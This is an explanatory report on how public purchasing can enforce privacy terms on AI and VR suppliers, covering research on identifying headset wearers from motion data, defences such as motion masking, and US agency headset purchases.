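# Government purchasing of AI and immersive technology as a way to enforce safety and privacy

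## How a government purchase can set conditions on a technology supplier

Procurement is the process a public body uses to choose a supplier, sign a contract and check that the supplier carries it out. The US federal government planned to spend about $140 billion on information technology in fiscal year 2025, according to *Cloud Computing* (2026), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Besides seeking a low price, a buyer of that size can ask where the supplier stores data, who may read it and how fast the supplier must report a breach. It can refuse to sign the contract if the answers are inadequate.

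Leverage is the power to change what a supplier does by offering, conditioning or withdrawing a contract. Public bodies govern the behaviour of technology suppliers mainly through procurement, according to *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026), and some politicians want to use it more deliberately. In an executive order on AI signed on 30 March 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California called procurement one of the most powerful tools governments have for shaping markets (Bloomberg Government, *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*, 2026).

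### Headsets and the data they need

Governments can set such conditions on products such as AI services and immersive technology. Immersive systems, usually worn as a headset, place a user in or among digital content. Four Australian regulators define the terms in the Digital Platform Regulators Forum's *Examination of technology* (2025). Virtual reality replaces the wearer's surroundings with a simulated world, augmented reality adds digital objects to a view of the real world, and mixed reality also lets those objects interact with the real world. Extended reality, or XR, covers all three.

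A headset cannot work without tracking its wearer. *Immersive technologies*, a study by the Dutch Rathenau Instituut, describes a loop in which sensors record where the eyes point, software works out what the wearer is looking at, and the device redraws the scene to match. The stream of head, hand and sometimes eye positions that feeds this loop is called motion telemetry. It may also support guesses about identity, stress or conditions such as autism, and experiments have tested how far some of those guesses can go. Because a buyer cannot forbid collection, it has to set conditions on what happens to the data afterwards, above all on whether it stays on the device, where other parties cannot use it for profiling, or goes to the supplier's servers.

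### One purchase from start to finish

A public hospital that wants forty headsets and a physiotherapy program to run on them can talk to suppliers before it invites bids. No condition is binding at this stage, but the hospital can learn whether any supplier is able to keep motion data on the device, and so whether it is realistic to require this. It should read developer manuals as well as brochures. The Rathenau researchers learned from such manuals that some Pico, Varjo and HTC headsets give developers access to changes in pupil size, which consumer information does not always make clear. In *Procurement tools for AI regulation by contract*, Sanchez-Graells, a procurement lawyer at the University of Bristol, doubts that market consultation helps much. Technology companies guard their secrets and have little reason to give free advice, he argues, and those that do take part may steer the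 buyer towards what they already sell.

Next the hospital writes the specification, the requirements that every bid must meet. It should include privacy conditions that a tester could confirm, such as that raw motion data stays on the headset or that the software runs without a personal account at the manufacturer. No supplier can promise absolute digital security, so the buyer asks for practices instead, such as a plan for handling breaches. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for public buyers of AI, advises teams that buy off the shelf to compare the vendor's standard licence with their requirements to find gaps. Teams can write those requirements into the contract only if the system is customised or purpose-built.

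Eligibility rules determine who may compete. The hospital can require a security certificate, or exclude a company that broke its promises on an earlier contract. In the EU, though, it must judge for itself whether a supplier is unreliable and cannot simply adopt another authority's finding. It may lack the expertise to do this.

Award criteria are the published measures a buyer uses to score competing bids. They can reward a supplier for going beyond the minimum, for instance by giving extra points for deleting session records after thirty days instead of ninety. Explainability in an AI system is harder to score than a deletion period. According to Sanchez-Graells, a buyer would have to decide whether it wants an explanation of every output or of the model in general, what the explanation must contain, and which of several contested methods should produce it.

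The contract can limit the use of data to the treatment of patients, give the hospital a right to audit, and set a deadline for reporting breaches. A flow-down clause can require the main supplier to impose the same duties on its subcontractors. Exit terms can make it possible to leave the supplier, through duties such as data export, deletion, notice and help with the move. In practice such clauses are scarce. Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and classed 77% of the provisions as standard boilerplate, 3.0% as dealing with cybersecurity and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. A count of provisions is a crude measure, since one well-drafted clause can be as effective as twenty others. But EU buyers face a further difficulty even with good clauses. Under recent case law,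 they may not assess compliance with performance conditions when they pick the winner. They can only collect promises, so they risk awarding the contract "to the best liar", as Sanchez-Graells puts it.

Checks after the contract is signed therefore matter. The hospital can refuse to accept the headsets until its own tests, such as a capture of their network traffic, confirm what the bid promised. It can then review logs and audit reports for as long as the contract runs. In US federal purchases, a contracting officer is responsible for compliance, and a representative monitors the technical side. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) shows that this monitoring can be incomplete. Of the eight cloud systems it examined at four agencies, only three had full continuous monitoring. Most of the agencies had a monitoring plan but did not always review the security material that providers sent. For three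 of the eight systems, the service agreements did not consistently define performance measures or how to enforce them. The eight systems are too few to represent the whole government, and GAO did not present them as a representative sample.

The hospital can reopen the terms at renewal, when the supplier again risks losing the contract. Renewals may be rare, since some state contracts last a decade or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

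### What the law lets a buyer ask

Public buyers have less freedom than private ones, because they spend public money and must treat bidders equally. The EU's 2014 procurement directive requires conditions to relate to what the authority is buying. Our hospital may insist that these forty headsets keep motion data on the device, but not that the manufacturer do the same for all its customers. Sanchez-Graells warns that, for the same reason, a buyer that asks bidders to sign a voluntary code of conduct, or to explain their general contribution to trustworthy technology, could breach the rule that requirements be justified and proportionate.

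Equal treatment adds more constraints. The buyer must accept a bidder that meets a technical requirement by equivalent means, even if it lacks the certificate the buyer had in mind. Scoring must be objective enough to allow a concrete comparison between bids. A requirement that the buyer cannot verify before the award would most likely be unlawful. In the United States, the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 similarly lets agencies write restrictive specifications only as far as their needs require.

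These rules protect bidders from favouritism, but they make it hard to require the qualities that safety advocates care about. Where no independent standard for "trustworthy" AI exists, a buyer that needs an objective criterion will tend to borrow the industry's own standard. Sanchez-Graells concludes that the public buyer then takes its rules from the market it hoped to regulate.

### Buying compared with regulating

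A government's purchase conditions bind only the suppliers that choose to sell to it, and they end with the contract, whereas a regulator can set rules for a whole market and punish those who break them. A company that dislikes a condition can decline the contract and keep selling to other customers as before. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, also objects to this approach on democratic grounds, because agreements between an agency and a vendor lack the public deliberation, accountability and durability of statutes.

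Setting conditions through purchasing is attractive because no legislature has to vote. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the US government's common purchasing, drafted a contract clause for AI in 2026. Government is also an unusually strong customer because it can end a federal contract for its own convenience or direct changes to the work. A contractor that disagrees must typically keep working and seek money later.

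Enforcement against the supplier is weaker than it looks. A breach usually leads to a claim for money, which does little for a patient whose records have leaked. The damages may also be out of proportion to the contract's value, whereas an independent regulator can impose sanctions. In Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, a review of Sanchez-Graells's work also raises a problem inside government. The purchasing office acts for the department that wants the product, so it is badly placed to police that department's use of it.

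Conditions that rest only on regulation are also easy to remove. Between April and October 2025, the US government revised all 53 parts of its main purchasing rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, under an executive order to keep only provisions that statute or sound procurement required. Tillipman argues that as the default rules shrink, more depends on what each agency negotiates.

### When a condition reaches other customers

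Since a condition must concern the purchase, it spreads to a supplier's other customers only when maintaining one product costs less than maintaining two. Captions or keyboard controls in an office program are likely to spread, because removing them for private buyers would cost the developer extra. Conditions on where data is stored and who may access it are easier to limit to government customers.

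Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High, or GCC High, is a separate suite of cloud services for sensitive government data. The US Justice Department chose it partly because the department's rules allowed only US citizens to help run its systems, unless a waiver was granted. In 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers based in China to maintain Defense Department cloud systems. Microsoft then announced that it would stop doing so for Defense Department work, but it did not extend that promise to its other customers.

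### Two American precedents

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act has long required federal agencies to buy and use information technology that is accessible to people with disabilities. GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report* is based on answers from 60 agencies and 152 of their components. Among the agencies, 48% almost always put accessibility requirements in their invitations to bid, but only 30% almost always checked the delivered product, and about a quarter rarely or never did. Average conformance was 1.96 on a five-point scale.

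Agencies with better purchasing practices did not have more accessible technology among the products they tested, while agencies with better testing and repair did. The data are self-reported and limited (agencies had tested about 5% of their software), and agencies that test widely tend to report worse scores. Even so, the pattern fits the conclusion of the U.S. Access Board's *General Services Administration Publishes Annual Governmentwide Section 508 Assessment* (2026) that purchasing practices have strengthened but the government still falls short of its legal duty. Deadlines for fixing defects seem to help. About 70% of agencies set none, but those that did reported meeting them 80% to 90% of the time.

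The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews a cloud supplier's security once, before the purchase, and other agencies can then reuse the result. The White House budget office created the programme in 2011, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. GAO found that authorisations by 24 large agencies rose by about 60% between July 2019 and April 2023, and MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Hits 500 Authorized Cloud Services* reported that the programme passed 500 authorised services in 2026. GSA estimates that a review now takes about five weeks, down from more than a year, according to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025). ProPublica found that the programme's staff had meanwhile shrunk to roughly two dozen, so reviews may be faster because of automation, less scrutiny or both.

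Agencies could install Microsoft's GCC High while FedRAMP was still reviewing it, which exposed a weakness in the programme. FedRAMP's reviewers began asking Microsoft in 2020 for diagrams of how the service encrypts data in transit, and by late 2024 they still lacked confidence in its security. FedRAMP authorised it anyway, with a warning to buyers, largely because many agencies had already installed it. ProPublica based its account on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former officials and contractors. Microsoft says it provided "comprehensive documentation" throughout, and GSA says it has since strengthened the programme's oversight.

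### Four questions for reading a purchase

Whether a purchase condition holds depends largely on whether the supplier has enough to lose and whether the buyer can write the requirement precisely, check compliance, and leave the supplier.

A supplier weighs the cost of meeting a condition against the sales it would keep by meeting it. Two small cloud companies told GAO that they had spent between $367,000 and $3 million updating their infrastructure for FedRAMP. The US housing department was midway through a purchase when its vendor gave up its authorisation as too costly to maintain, and the department had to start again. Officials at 11 agencies told GAO that they had delayed or abandoned purchases because a vendor could not or would not go through the process. The suppliers in these cases stayed away without breaking a contract, and a small buyer with strict terms should expect the same.

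Precise requirements matter because a supplier can contest vague ones. John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with FedRAMP, blamed the long dispute on the lack of a standard for the diagrams and compared the requests to a "rock fetching exercise". Former reviewers responded that Amazon and Google routinely supplied that level of detail. Whoever was right, a published template in 2020 would have settled the matter sooner.

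Government buyers often rely on others to check that a supplier meets their conditions. FedRAMP's outside assessors are paid by the companies they assess. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two of these assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately admitted they could not get the information they needed from Microsoft to do a proper assessment. Kratos stands by its official assessment.

Lock-in occurs when leaving a supplier is so expensive or disruptive that the buyer stays on worse terms. It builds up as staff learn one system and other systems come to depend on it. Labor Department officials told GAO that even when their code could run on any cloud, the security arrangements and cost models around it generally relied on one vendor's technology. Headsets carry a similar risk, since the Australian regulators found little interoperability between different suppliers' immersive environments.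 Lock-in can make good answers to the other three questions useless, as it did with GCC High, where the reviewers knew what they wanted and that they had not received it. A buyer therefore has to secure its exit terms before it signs, while it can still walk away.

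## What headset motion data reveals about the wearer

A hospital that wants a contract term on headset motion data needs to know what the recordings could reveal about the wearer. Otherwise it may use its bargaining power on a harmless detail or accept a safeguard that does not work. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on a single video game. The results are striking, but some apply to a physiotherapy ward better than others.

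### What a headset records

A typical system tracks the headset and a controller in each hand. It measures the position of each along three axes and its rotation around three axes, so every reading holds 18 numbers. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual rate as 60 to 144 readings a second. A hundred seconds of use therefore yields between 108,000 and 259,200 numbers.

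The device has to use the readings at once, because even a slight delay in redrawing the scene can make the wearer sick. In a program with several users, the application also sends the readings to a server, which passes them to the other users' devices so they can draw the wearer's avatar, the figure that represents the wearer in the virtual room. The manufacturer, the software developer, the server's operator and the other participants can all see some version of this data. Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 134 papers on motion privacy in *SoK*, point out that none of these parties has to break into anything to get it. Outsiders can also find recordings in research datasets and on public leaderboards.

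### Picking one player out of 55,541

The first large study used Beat Saber, a game where players slice flying blocks in time with music. Many players install BeatLeader, an add-on that publishes their scores with motion recordings so rivals can check for cheating. Nair and colleagues obtained about 2.7 million recordings by 55,541 players in more than 40 countries from BeatLeader's administrators. They split each player's recordings by session, so the training and test data almost always came from different days. Without that split, a model could have identified players by where they stood in the room that day.

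Their method turns each sliced block into a row of 232 numbers. It uses the motion in the second before the cut and the second after. Each reading holds 21 numbers, with each object's rotation recorded as four numbers instead of three because that format worked better in a trial on 500 players. For each of the 21, the method calculates the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation over each second, which gives 105 numbers for the second before the cut and 105 for the second after. The other 22 describe the block and the cut, such as the block's colour, the angle of the saber and the timing error. At this rate, 100 seconds of play become 50 rows.

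The classifier is built from decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Training time and memory grow with the square of the number of people to tell apart, and Nair and colleagues estimated that a single model for everyone would need more than seven days and nearly four terabytes of memory. They instead trained ten models on about 5,500 players each. Every model produces a match for a new recording, but the model whose group contains the real player is usually the most confident. They then trained ten more models on the same players, shuffled into different groups. The right player tends to score well in both groupings, while a false match seldom does, so the method adds the logarithms of the two probabilities and picks the player with the highest total. Finally, the researchers used a separate set of recordings to find players whom these twenty models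 mixed up, and trained five more models only on those players. Accuracy was 90.2% with one layer of models, 91.0% with two and 94.3% with all three. Training took about twelve hours on ten ordinary servers.

With five minutes of training data per player, the system picked the right person out of 55,541 players in 94.33% of cases from 100 seconds of motion, 73.20% from 10 seconds and 48.45% from 2 seconds. A random guess would be right 0.0018% of the time.

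The model identifies players partly by their body size. The eight most useful features are stand-ins for height and reach, and the researchers estimate that these supply about 12 bits of information, enough to separate some 4,000 people (2 to the power of 12 is 4,096). Singling out one person among 55,541 takes nearly 16 bits, and the rest has to come from how people move. Height and arm length could be enough to identify someone in a hospital, where the pool may be a few hundred patients.

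Experienced players are also easier to identify. The model identified players with 100 or more recordings more than 99.5% of the time but was much less accurate for those with five or fewer, even though it trained on the same amount of data for each player. Nair and colleagues think that practice gives people a repeatable style. If so, a patient trying an unfamiliar exercise would probably be harder to identify, as the novices were.

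### Guessing age, income and health

In a companion study, *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users*, Nair, Rack and colleagues (2023) tested what else can be inferred from motion data. They surveyed 1,006 Beat Saber players and collected their public recordings. They turned the survey answers into 45 two-way questions, such as whether a player earned more or less than $100,000 a year, and trained a neural network to answer each one. They tested each network on ten people from each side who were left out of its training, with 100 recordings per person, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives a selection of results.

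| Attribute | Correct per person | Correct per recording |
|---|---|---|
| Headset model | 90% | 74.3% |
| Age | 85% | 71.3% |
| Income | 85% | 61.0% |
| Height | 75% | 62.9% |
| Ethnicity | 65% | 60.0% |
| Sex | 65% | 58.8% |
| Any physical disability | 60% | 57.3% |
| Handedness | 55% | 50.0% |
| Any mental disability | 55% | 48.7% |
| Political orientation | 50% | 50.2% |

The paper's main claim is that the network predicted 37 of the 45 attributes with high statistical significance. That count treats each recording as separate evidence, although each person contributed 100 recordings and each test group had only 20 people. When the test counts people instead of recordings, six attributes pass the same threshold: headset, controller, controller grip, age, income and total playing time. The network identified sex correctly for 13 of 20 people, and random guessing would do at least that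 well about one time in eight. Several attributes showed no signal, including political orientation, even though it is described in the paper's discussion as an opening for targeted influence.

The network may also have guessed some attributes indirectly. It could tell headsets apart, so it may have inferred income partly from the price of the headset. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that hidden correlations may lie behind many of the findings, that players reported their own attributes, and that more than 80% of the players were male. An employer or insurer sorting people would not care why a guess worked, but a buyer should not conclude from this study that motion data reveals a patient's diagnosis. There is little research on that question. Of the 62 papers on attacks that Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed, 49 dealt with recognising people and 8 with health or physiology.

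Motion data may reveal momentary states of mind more easily than lasting traits. *Understanding Cognitive States from Head & Hand Motion Data* (2025) recorded people making structured decisions in virtual reality and labelled the moments when they felt confused, hesitant or ready. Models given only head and hand motion recognised these states about as well as human observers. If an agency buys headsets for staff training, a supplier or manager could therefore grade trainees on hesitation without telling them.

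### Other applications, later dates and strangers

Beat Saber players are unusually easy to identify from their motion because they all respond to the same prompts with fast, practised swings. Other single activities can also identify people, though in much smaller groups. *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) lists earlier identification results: 95% among 511 people who watched 360-degree videos, 91% among 60 users of a training application, and 70% among 232 people in a virtual classroom. The weakest result was 40% among 22 people who did simple tasks such as pointing and typing.

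Recognising someone in one program from recordings made in another is much harder. In *Motion-Based User Identification across XR and Metaverse Applications* (2025), Schach, Rack and colleagues had 49 people use five programs for 10 to 15 minutes each: two rhythm games, two shooting games and a conversation in a virtual room. They used similarity learning, which trains a model to turn each stretch of motion into a point in an abstract space, with one person's points close together. *Versatile User Identification in Extended Reality using Pretrained Similarity-Learning* (2023) had already explored using this method to recognise new people without retraining. Schach and colleagues trained the model on 23 people, tuned it on 9 and tested it on the remaining 17.

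The model identified the right person 83.1% of the time within one program and 18.0% across programs, compared with roughly 6% for guessing among 17 people. With ten minutes of data, these figures rose to 100% and 30.8%, and accuracy between the two shooting games passed 50%, probably because both let people move freely. The right person was among the top three candidates 56% of the time.

Schach and colleagues called the present threat "moderate at best". In the journal version, Schach, Rack and colleagues (2026) still describe the risk as limited but expect it to grow rapidly as models learn to generalise. The study's set-up could make the risk look higher or lower than it is. All of a person's recordings came from one sitting with one headset, which makes matching easier, but 23 people is a tiny training set, and results in the Beat Saber studies improved sharply with more data. A hospital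 should probably assume that a company holding many hours of motion from many programs could do better than 18%.

Wearers are also harder to recognise in a later session because they learn the task, tire, and play in different surroundings, according to *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (2026), a benchmark built on 71 people who played the shooting game Half-Life: Alyx in two sessions. *Kinetic Signatures* tested 24 people on virtual sports and exercises and tried to recognise them a week later. The best evidence for a longer-lasting pattern comes from *Effect of Data Degradation on Motion Re-Identification* (Nair, Miller and colleagues, 2024), which trained on the first 400 recordings of each of 500 Beat Saber players and tested on their latest ones. It reached near-perfect accuracy, but these were the 500 most active players in the dataset. How well anyone could recognise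 an occasional user after six months is still largely unknown.

In the 55,541-player test, everyone the system had to identify was already on its list, but a real observer will also meet people who are not. Nair and colleagues tested this situation with 555 known players and 555 new ones. Their system correctly accepted 93.3% of the known players and wrongly accepted 8.1% of the new ones. That error rate is tolerable when half the people are known, but it produces mostly false matches when few are. If 10,000 people pass through a virtual space and only 100 are on the observer's list, the system would flag about 93 of those 100 and about 800 strangers, so nearly nine in ten matches would be false. Motion data is therefore better suited to identifying someone from a complete list, such as the patients on a ward, than to finding a listed person in a crowd.

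### Eye tracking

Many newer headsets also track the eyes, mainly so that they can draw full detail only where the wearer is looking. Eye trackers measure where and how long the gaze rests, how fast it jumps and, in some models, how wide the pupil opens. In a review of data collection in virtual shopping, Hassanin, Fu and colleagues (2025) report that researchers have tried to use this data to infer interests, expertise, emotional state, and health matters such as drug addiction.

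Eye movement appears in 28 of the 62 attack papers that Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed, as often as hand movement. Eye-movement research has no equivalent of the Beat Saber study, though. In one experiment that Nair and colleagues cite, researchers inferred the age and gender of about 35 people from eye, head and hand data together, but that result does not establish a rate for the general public.

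For a buyer, the combination of motion data streams matters most. Ibragimov and colleagues report that attacks on several streams at once can work better than attacks on one, and that an attacker who finds the eye data protected can switch to the head data. No paper in their review tested all five kinds of motion (head, hands, eyes, face and full body) together.

### Blurring the data

A simple defence would be to degrade the recordings. Nair, Miller and colleagues tested four ways of doing this on data from their 500 players: adding random noise to every value, cutting the frame rate, rounding the values and removing data channels. Even when the noise had a standard deviation of two metres, the model named every player correctly once it could use a whole session. It also did so with one reading per second, with all values rounded to the nearest metre, or with only the left hand's rotation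 recorded as a single number. Single 30-second samples became harder to identify, but errors in individual samples cancel out over a session. The tests covered one game and players with hundreds of recordings each, and did not combine the four methods. Even so, a supplier that offers rounding or a lower frame rate as anonymisation is providing very little protection.

A more careful approach puts the noise where it counts. Nair, Munilla-Garrido and Song (2022), in *Going Incognito in the Metaverse*, built MetaGuard, an add-on that disguises body measurements such as height, arm span and the distance between the eyes. At the start of each session it draws a random offset for each measurement and holds it fixed until the session ends, so that an observer cannot average the noise away. The method gives a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. For any two true heights x and x′ within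 a set range, and any set S of heights an observer might see,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S],

where M is the noisy process and ε (epsilon) sets the strength. A small ε means that tall and short people look nearly alike. At MetaGuard's strongest setting ε for height is 1, so whatever the observer sees can be at most about 2.7 times likelier for one true height than for another. At the weakest setting ε is 5 and the ratio can reach about 148, which is not much of a promise.

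Even that weak setting cut an attacker's success at estimating the distance between a wearer's eyes by 68% and height (to within 5 cm) by 17%. But mirroring the world at random, which MetaGuard does to hide whether someone is left-handed, makes text appear backwards, and competitive players may have to switch off the arm-span protection. The researchers chose the settings by trying the games themselves, one as a novice and one as an expert.

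Within about a year, a group that included two of MetaGuard's three authors had defeated it. In the masking study, a neural network trained on 1,000 players still identified 81.3% of those who used MetaGuard, compared with 96.5% with no protection. When the network was trained on MetaGuard's output, it identified 96.3%. The add-on had altered lengths but not rotations, so the network learned to ignore the noisy measurements and use the unaltered ones. The differential privacy proof still held, but only for the measurements it covered.

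### Masking motion with a learned model

Nair and colleagues proposed deep motion masking as a replacement. They trained one network to detect whether two recordings show the same action, regardless of who performs it, and a second to detect whether two recordings come from the same person, regardless of the action. They then trained a third network to alter a recording so that the first network still classifies the action as the same but the second classifies the person as different. A new random code for each session determines the false identity, and a final network smooths the jitter. The masking adds less than a millisecond of delay.

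The table shows how often two of their attack models identified the right person among 1,000 players, where a random guess would be right 0.1% of the time. An unaware attacker has trained on ordinary recordings, and an adaptive attacker on recordings that went through the defence.

| Protection | Decision trees, unaware | Decision trees, adaptive | Neural network, unaware | Neural network, adaptive |
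|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 91.0% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| MetaGuard | 67.0% | 84.3% | 81.3% | 96.3% |
| Deep motion masking | 3.1% | 3.5% | 3.7% | 0.1% |

To test whether people would notice the masking, the researchers asked 182 participants, most of them expert players, to spot the altered replay in sets of four. Viewers picked out masked replays only slightly more often than they wrongly flagged untouched ones, which they did 18% of the time. In a simulation of 1,000 replays, masking changed the average score by 0.7%. It had a larger effect on the motion itself, moving cuts about 6.5 cm closer to or further from the centre of the block and changing swing angles by 4 to 5 degrees. Nair and colleagues warn that errors of this size may be intolerable in telemedicine or the remote control of equipment. For example, masking could prevent a physiotherapist from seeing whether a patient's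 shoulder has gained five degrees of movement since last week.

The privacy result has its own limits. The researchers trained the networks only on Beat Saber data, and the method offers no mathematical guarantee. They also assumed that an attacker would never have several masked sessions known to belong to the same person, but a supplier with named accounts has such sessions, as does a clinic that sees the same patient repeatedly.

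### Keeping the data on the headset

Noise and masking are both applied after the sensors have recorded the data, so neither restrains whoever controls the device. The MetaGuard paper acknowledges this. Ibragimov and colleagues found that only physical measures, such as shoes that change the wearer's gait or a cover over the eye sensors, protect against the headset's maker. Only 3 of the 50 defence papers they reviewed studied such measures.

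Processing on the device keeps the data accurate and reduces the number of parties that receive it. A physiotherapy program for one patient can count repetitions and measure angles on the headset and send the therapist only the totals. In shared virtual rooms, the other devices need some motion data to draw the avatar. For these rooms, the masking study suggests two channels, a masked stream for people to see and a protected one for precise measurements. The protected channel could use a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can prove which code it is running. The researchers did not build or measure that channel. In every version, the wearer still depends on the manufacturer's software to keep the data where the manufacturer says it is kept.

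### What a buyer could ask for and test

For a single-user program, the strongest contract term is still one that keeps raw motion data on the headset. Capturing network traffic may not reveal a violation if the traffic is encrypted and the tester can see only its volume. A tester would notice the full stream of 60 readings a second, which is about 4 kilobytes a second, assuming four bytes per number and no compression. But one reading a second, which still identified every player in the degradation study, is only 72 bytes a second, or about 260 kilobytes an hour, and could be hidden in an ordinary error report. A hospital should therefore ask the supplier for a way to read the traffic during acceptance tests, or require that the program run with no internet connection. It can test whether the program runs offline in an afternoon, and should then monitor what the headset sends once it reconnects.

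When motion data has to leave the device, the buyer can ask for evidence that the masking works, and should check what kind of attacker it was tested against. Of the 50 defence papers in the 2026 review, 26 tested only attackers who did not know about the defence, and 5 tested both those attackers and ones who did. *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests an anonymiser for full-body motion, treats an attacker who knows about the defence as the right assumption whenever the anonymiser is public, because anyone can run their own recordings through it and train on the result. Anyone could do the same with a commercial headset feature. The test should also include several sessions from each person, because the supplier will hold several too.

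Group size needs the same care, because 50% accuracy among two people is no better than chance. The defence studies used between 4 and 56,082 people, with a median of 61. Ibragimov and colleagues recommend reporting results at several group sizes, and a buyer can require this in a specification. The buyer can also run a small trial with, say, 20 volunteers and two sessions a week apart. If a capable attacker cannot identify people in a group of 20, it will not identify them in a group of 2,000 with the same data. If the attacker does identify any of the 20 volunteers, the masking has failed for a group the size of a ward. Therapists can use the same trial to check whether the masked motion is still accurate enough for treating patients.

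A buyer can ask for some protections that cost the supplier little. The supplier can keep eye and face tracking off unless the program uses them, and let the buyer's administrators control the switch. It can also delete raw recordings once the software has extracted the clinical measurements. Nair, Miller and colleagues advise treating motion data like other personally identifying data and sharing shorter recordings that cover fewer kinds of activity. Legal definitions of biometric data vary, but a recording without a name is not anonymous in practice if the same person's motion exists elsewhere under their name. Shortening recordings helps only up to a point, since ten seconds were enough to identify nearly three-quarters of the Beat Saber players.

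Testing a headset won't show a hospital what happens on the supplier's servers, such as whether the company has deleted last year's recordings or used them to train a model. The hospital needs audit rights to check, and a penalty large enough to deter violations.

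## How public agencies buy headsets and write privacy terms

Public agencies own thousands of headsets, but the published terms of their purchases seldom mention motion data. GAO's *Immersive Technologies* (2024) covers the 23 large civilian US agencies, all of which answered a questionnaire between September and November 2023. It does not cover the Defense Department. Seventeen agencies reported some activity with immersive technology in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, most often for training staff and reaching the public. Sixteen planned to expand their use between 2024 and 2028.

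These figures are a weak guide to the number of headsets because GAO's definition covered anything that combines the physical environment with digital content, including phone apps, flat-screen simulators and projection rooms. The Department of Homeland Security trained nearly 10,000 employees in fiscal year 2022, but that count includes training on simulators as well as other systems. The Labor Department's only activity was a course on trench hazards. The headline number also overstates how firm the agencies' plans were. Ten agencies thought it very or extremely likely that they would adopt or expand their use, five thought it less likely, and the other eight answered "not at all likely" or "not sure".

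### What the security and privacy rules did in practice

Agencies that used immersive technology named high running costs and federal cybersecurity and privacy requirements as their top challenges. Cybersecurity requirements were the most common barrier among agencies with no plans to expand. GAO notes that newer devices track users' eyes and hands and map their surroundings, which may capture personally identifiable information.

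Privacy requirements depend on how an agency uses the headsets. They can include the Privacy Act of 1974, which covers records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or other personal identifier. The Act may not cover a log filed under a shared headset's serial number, even though the motion data in the log could identify the wearer.

Officials told GAO that some of their systems have no connection to the agency's network. This is an easy way to satisfy a security office, because a compromised headset then cannot reach the agency's other computers. It protects the wearer much less, because a headset on a guest network can still send data to its manufacturer, and the agency's own monitoring will not detect it.

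Two hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) made plans that keep headsets away from VA's servers, but only the Houston hospital's headsets could work without sending data to anyone. The Michael E. DeBakey VA Medical Center's *Virtual Reality (VR) Headsets for Employee Wellness*, a draft specification for 20 headsets in Houston, requires devices that never connect to VA's network and do not depend on Wi-Fi. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Virtual Reality (VR) Mental Fitness Training Software Subscription* (2024) describes the other hospital's plan to install new software on 29 Meta Quest 2 headsets over public Wi-Fi in Biloxi, Mississippi.

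### Veterans' health care

VA's stock of headsets has grown quickly since GAO's survey. *Use of Immersive Technology to Improve Veteran Mental Health Services*, a slide deck by Bailey, VA's immersive technology lead, counted more than 1,200 headsets in 2023. The Department of Veterans Affairs (2024) reported more than 3,500 by July 2024. *RelieVRx offers hope for Veterans with chronic pain*, a VA text that the Kansas Office of Veterans Services republished in January 2026, reports more than 4,700 across over 170 medical centres and clinics. Both later texts report about 10,000 "Veteran experiences", so either VA had not updated that count in 18 months or many headsets see little use.

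VA clinicians use headsets for pain, physical rehabilitation, suicide prevention and post-traumatic stress, and VA also trains staff on them. In exposure therapy, a clinician can place a patient opposite an aggressive virtual waitress, adjust the scene and watch the patient's vital signs. Caitlin Rawlins, a VA official who has helped lead the headset programme for more than eight years, gave this example in Nextgov's *In-home clinical uses of immersive tech will raise data privacy questions* (2025).

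Treatment is now moving into patients' homes. RelieVRx, an eight-week programme for chronic pain, is on VA's Federal Supply Schedule, a list of pre-negotiated contracts, so any VA provider can prescribe it. Clinicians have also sent out more than 700 home kits that combine goggles with real-time biofeedback, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *VA program deploys 700+ VR ‘mental wellness’ kits*. Mynd Immersive (2026), a supplier, announced in April that it would equip 45 more VA medical centres in partnership with Meta, after a home pilot with more than 500 veterans. (Meta has otherwise withdrawn from business sales of its headsets.)

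Rawlins told a conference that when a device captures data outside a VA facility, "it is no longer considered VA-owned data", and the department has less control over it. A patient could therefore have weaker privacy protection when doing a breathing exercise at home than when doing it on the same headset in a clinic. Rawlins wants clinicians to tell patients what a device collects, where the data goes and who can read it. That is sensible, but clinicians can pass on only what the supplier has disclosed. VA could address the problem more directly by requiring suppliers to handle home recordings under the same terms as clinic recordings. GAO's *Privacy and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the department has made progress on security controls for protected health information, some of which outside firms handle. Those controls do little for home patients if the department does not regard their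 recordings as its own.

### What VA's notices ask suppliers for

A purchase by the Department of Veterans Affairs' Connecticut hospitals shows that an agency can order headsets without setting terms for the data they collect. The department's notice, *Veteran VR Headsets* (2025), requested 24 Mynd headsets for home use, 13 for clinics and 20 bundles from another maker, Magic Horizons, or equivalents. Suppliers had a week to respond. The notice was the only solicitation document, and it contains no term on motion data, eye tracking, storage or deletion. The federal clauses it lists by number cover matters such as child labour, human trafficking and a ban on TikTok.

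The hospitals planned to compare quotes on price, past performance and speed of delivery, but the instructions to bidders rule out past performance, leaving only price and speed. Offering to delete all recordings overnight would therefore not have improved a supplier's chances.

The order was also reserved for small businesses owned by disabled veterans, so the winning bidder might well be a reseller. A reseller can promise that Mynd will not keep recordings, but that promise does not bind Mynd or the headset's manufacturer unless they also agree to it. A privacy term in this sort of purchase needs a flow-down clause that extends it to both companies.

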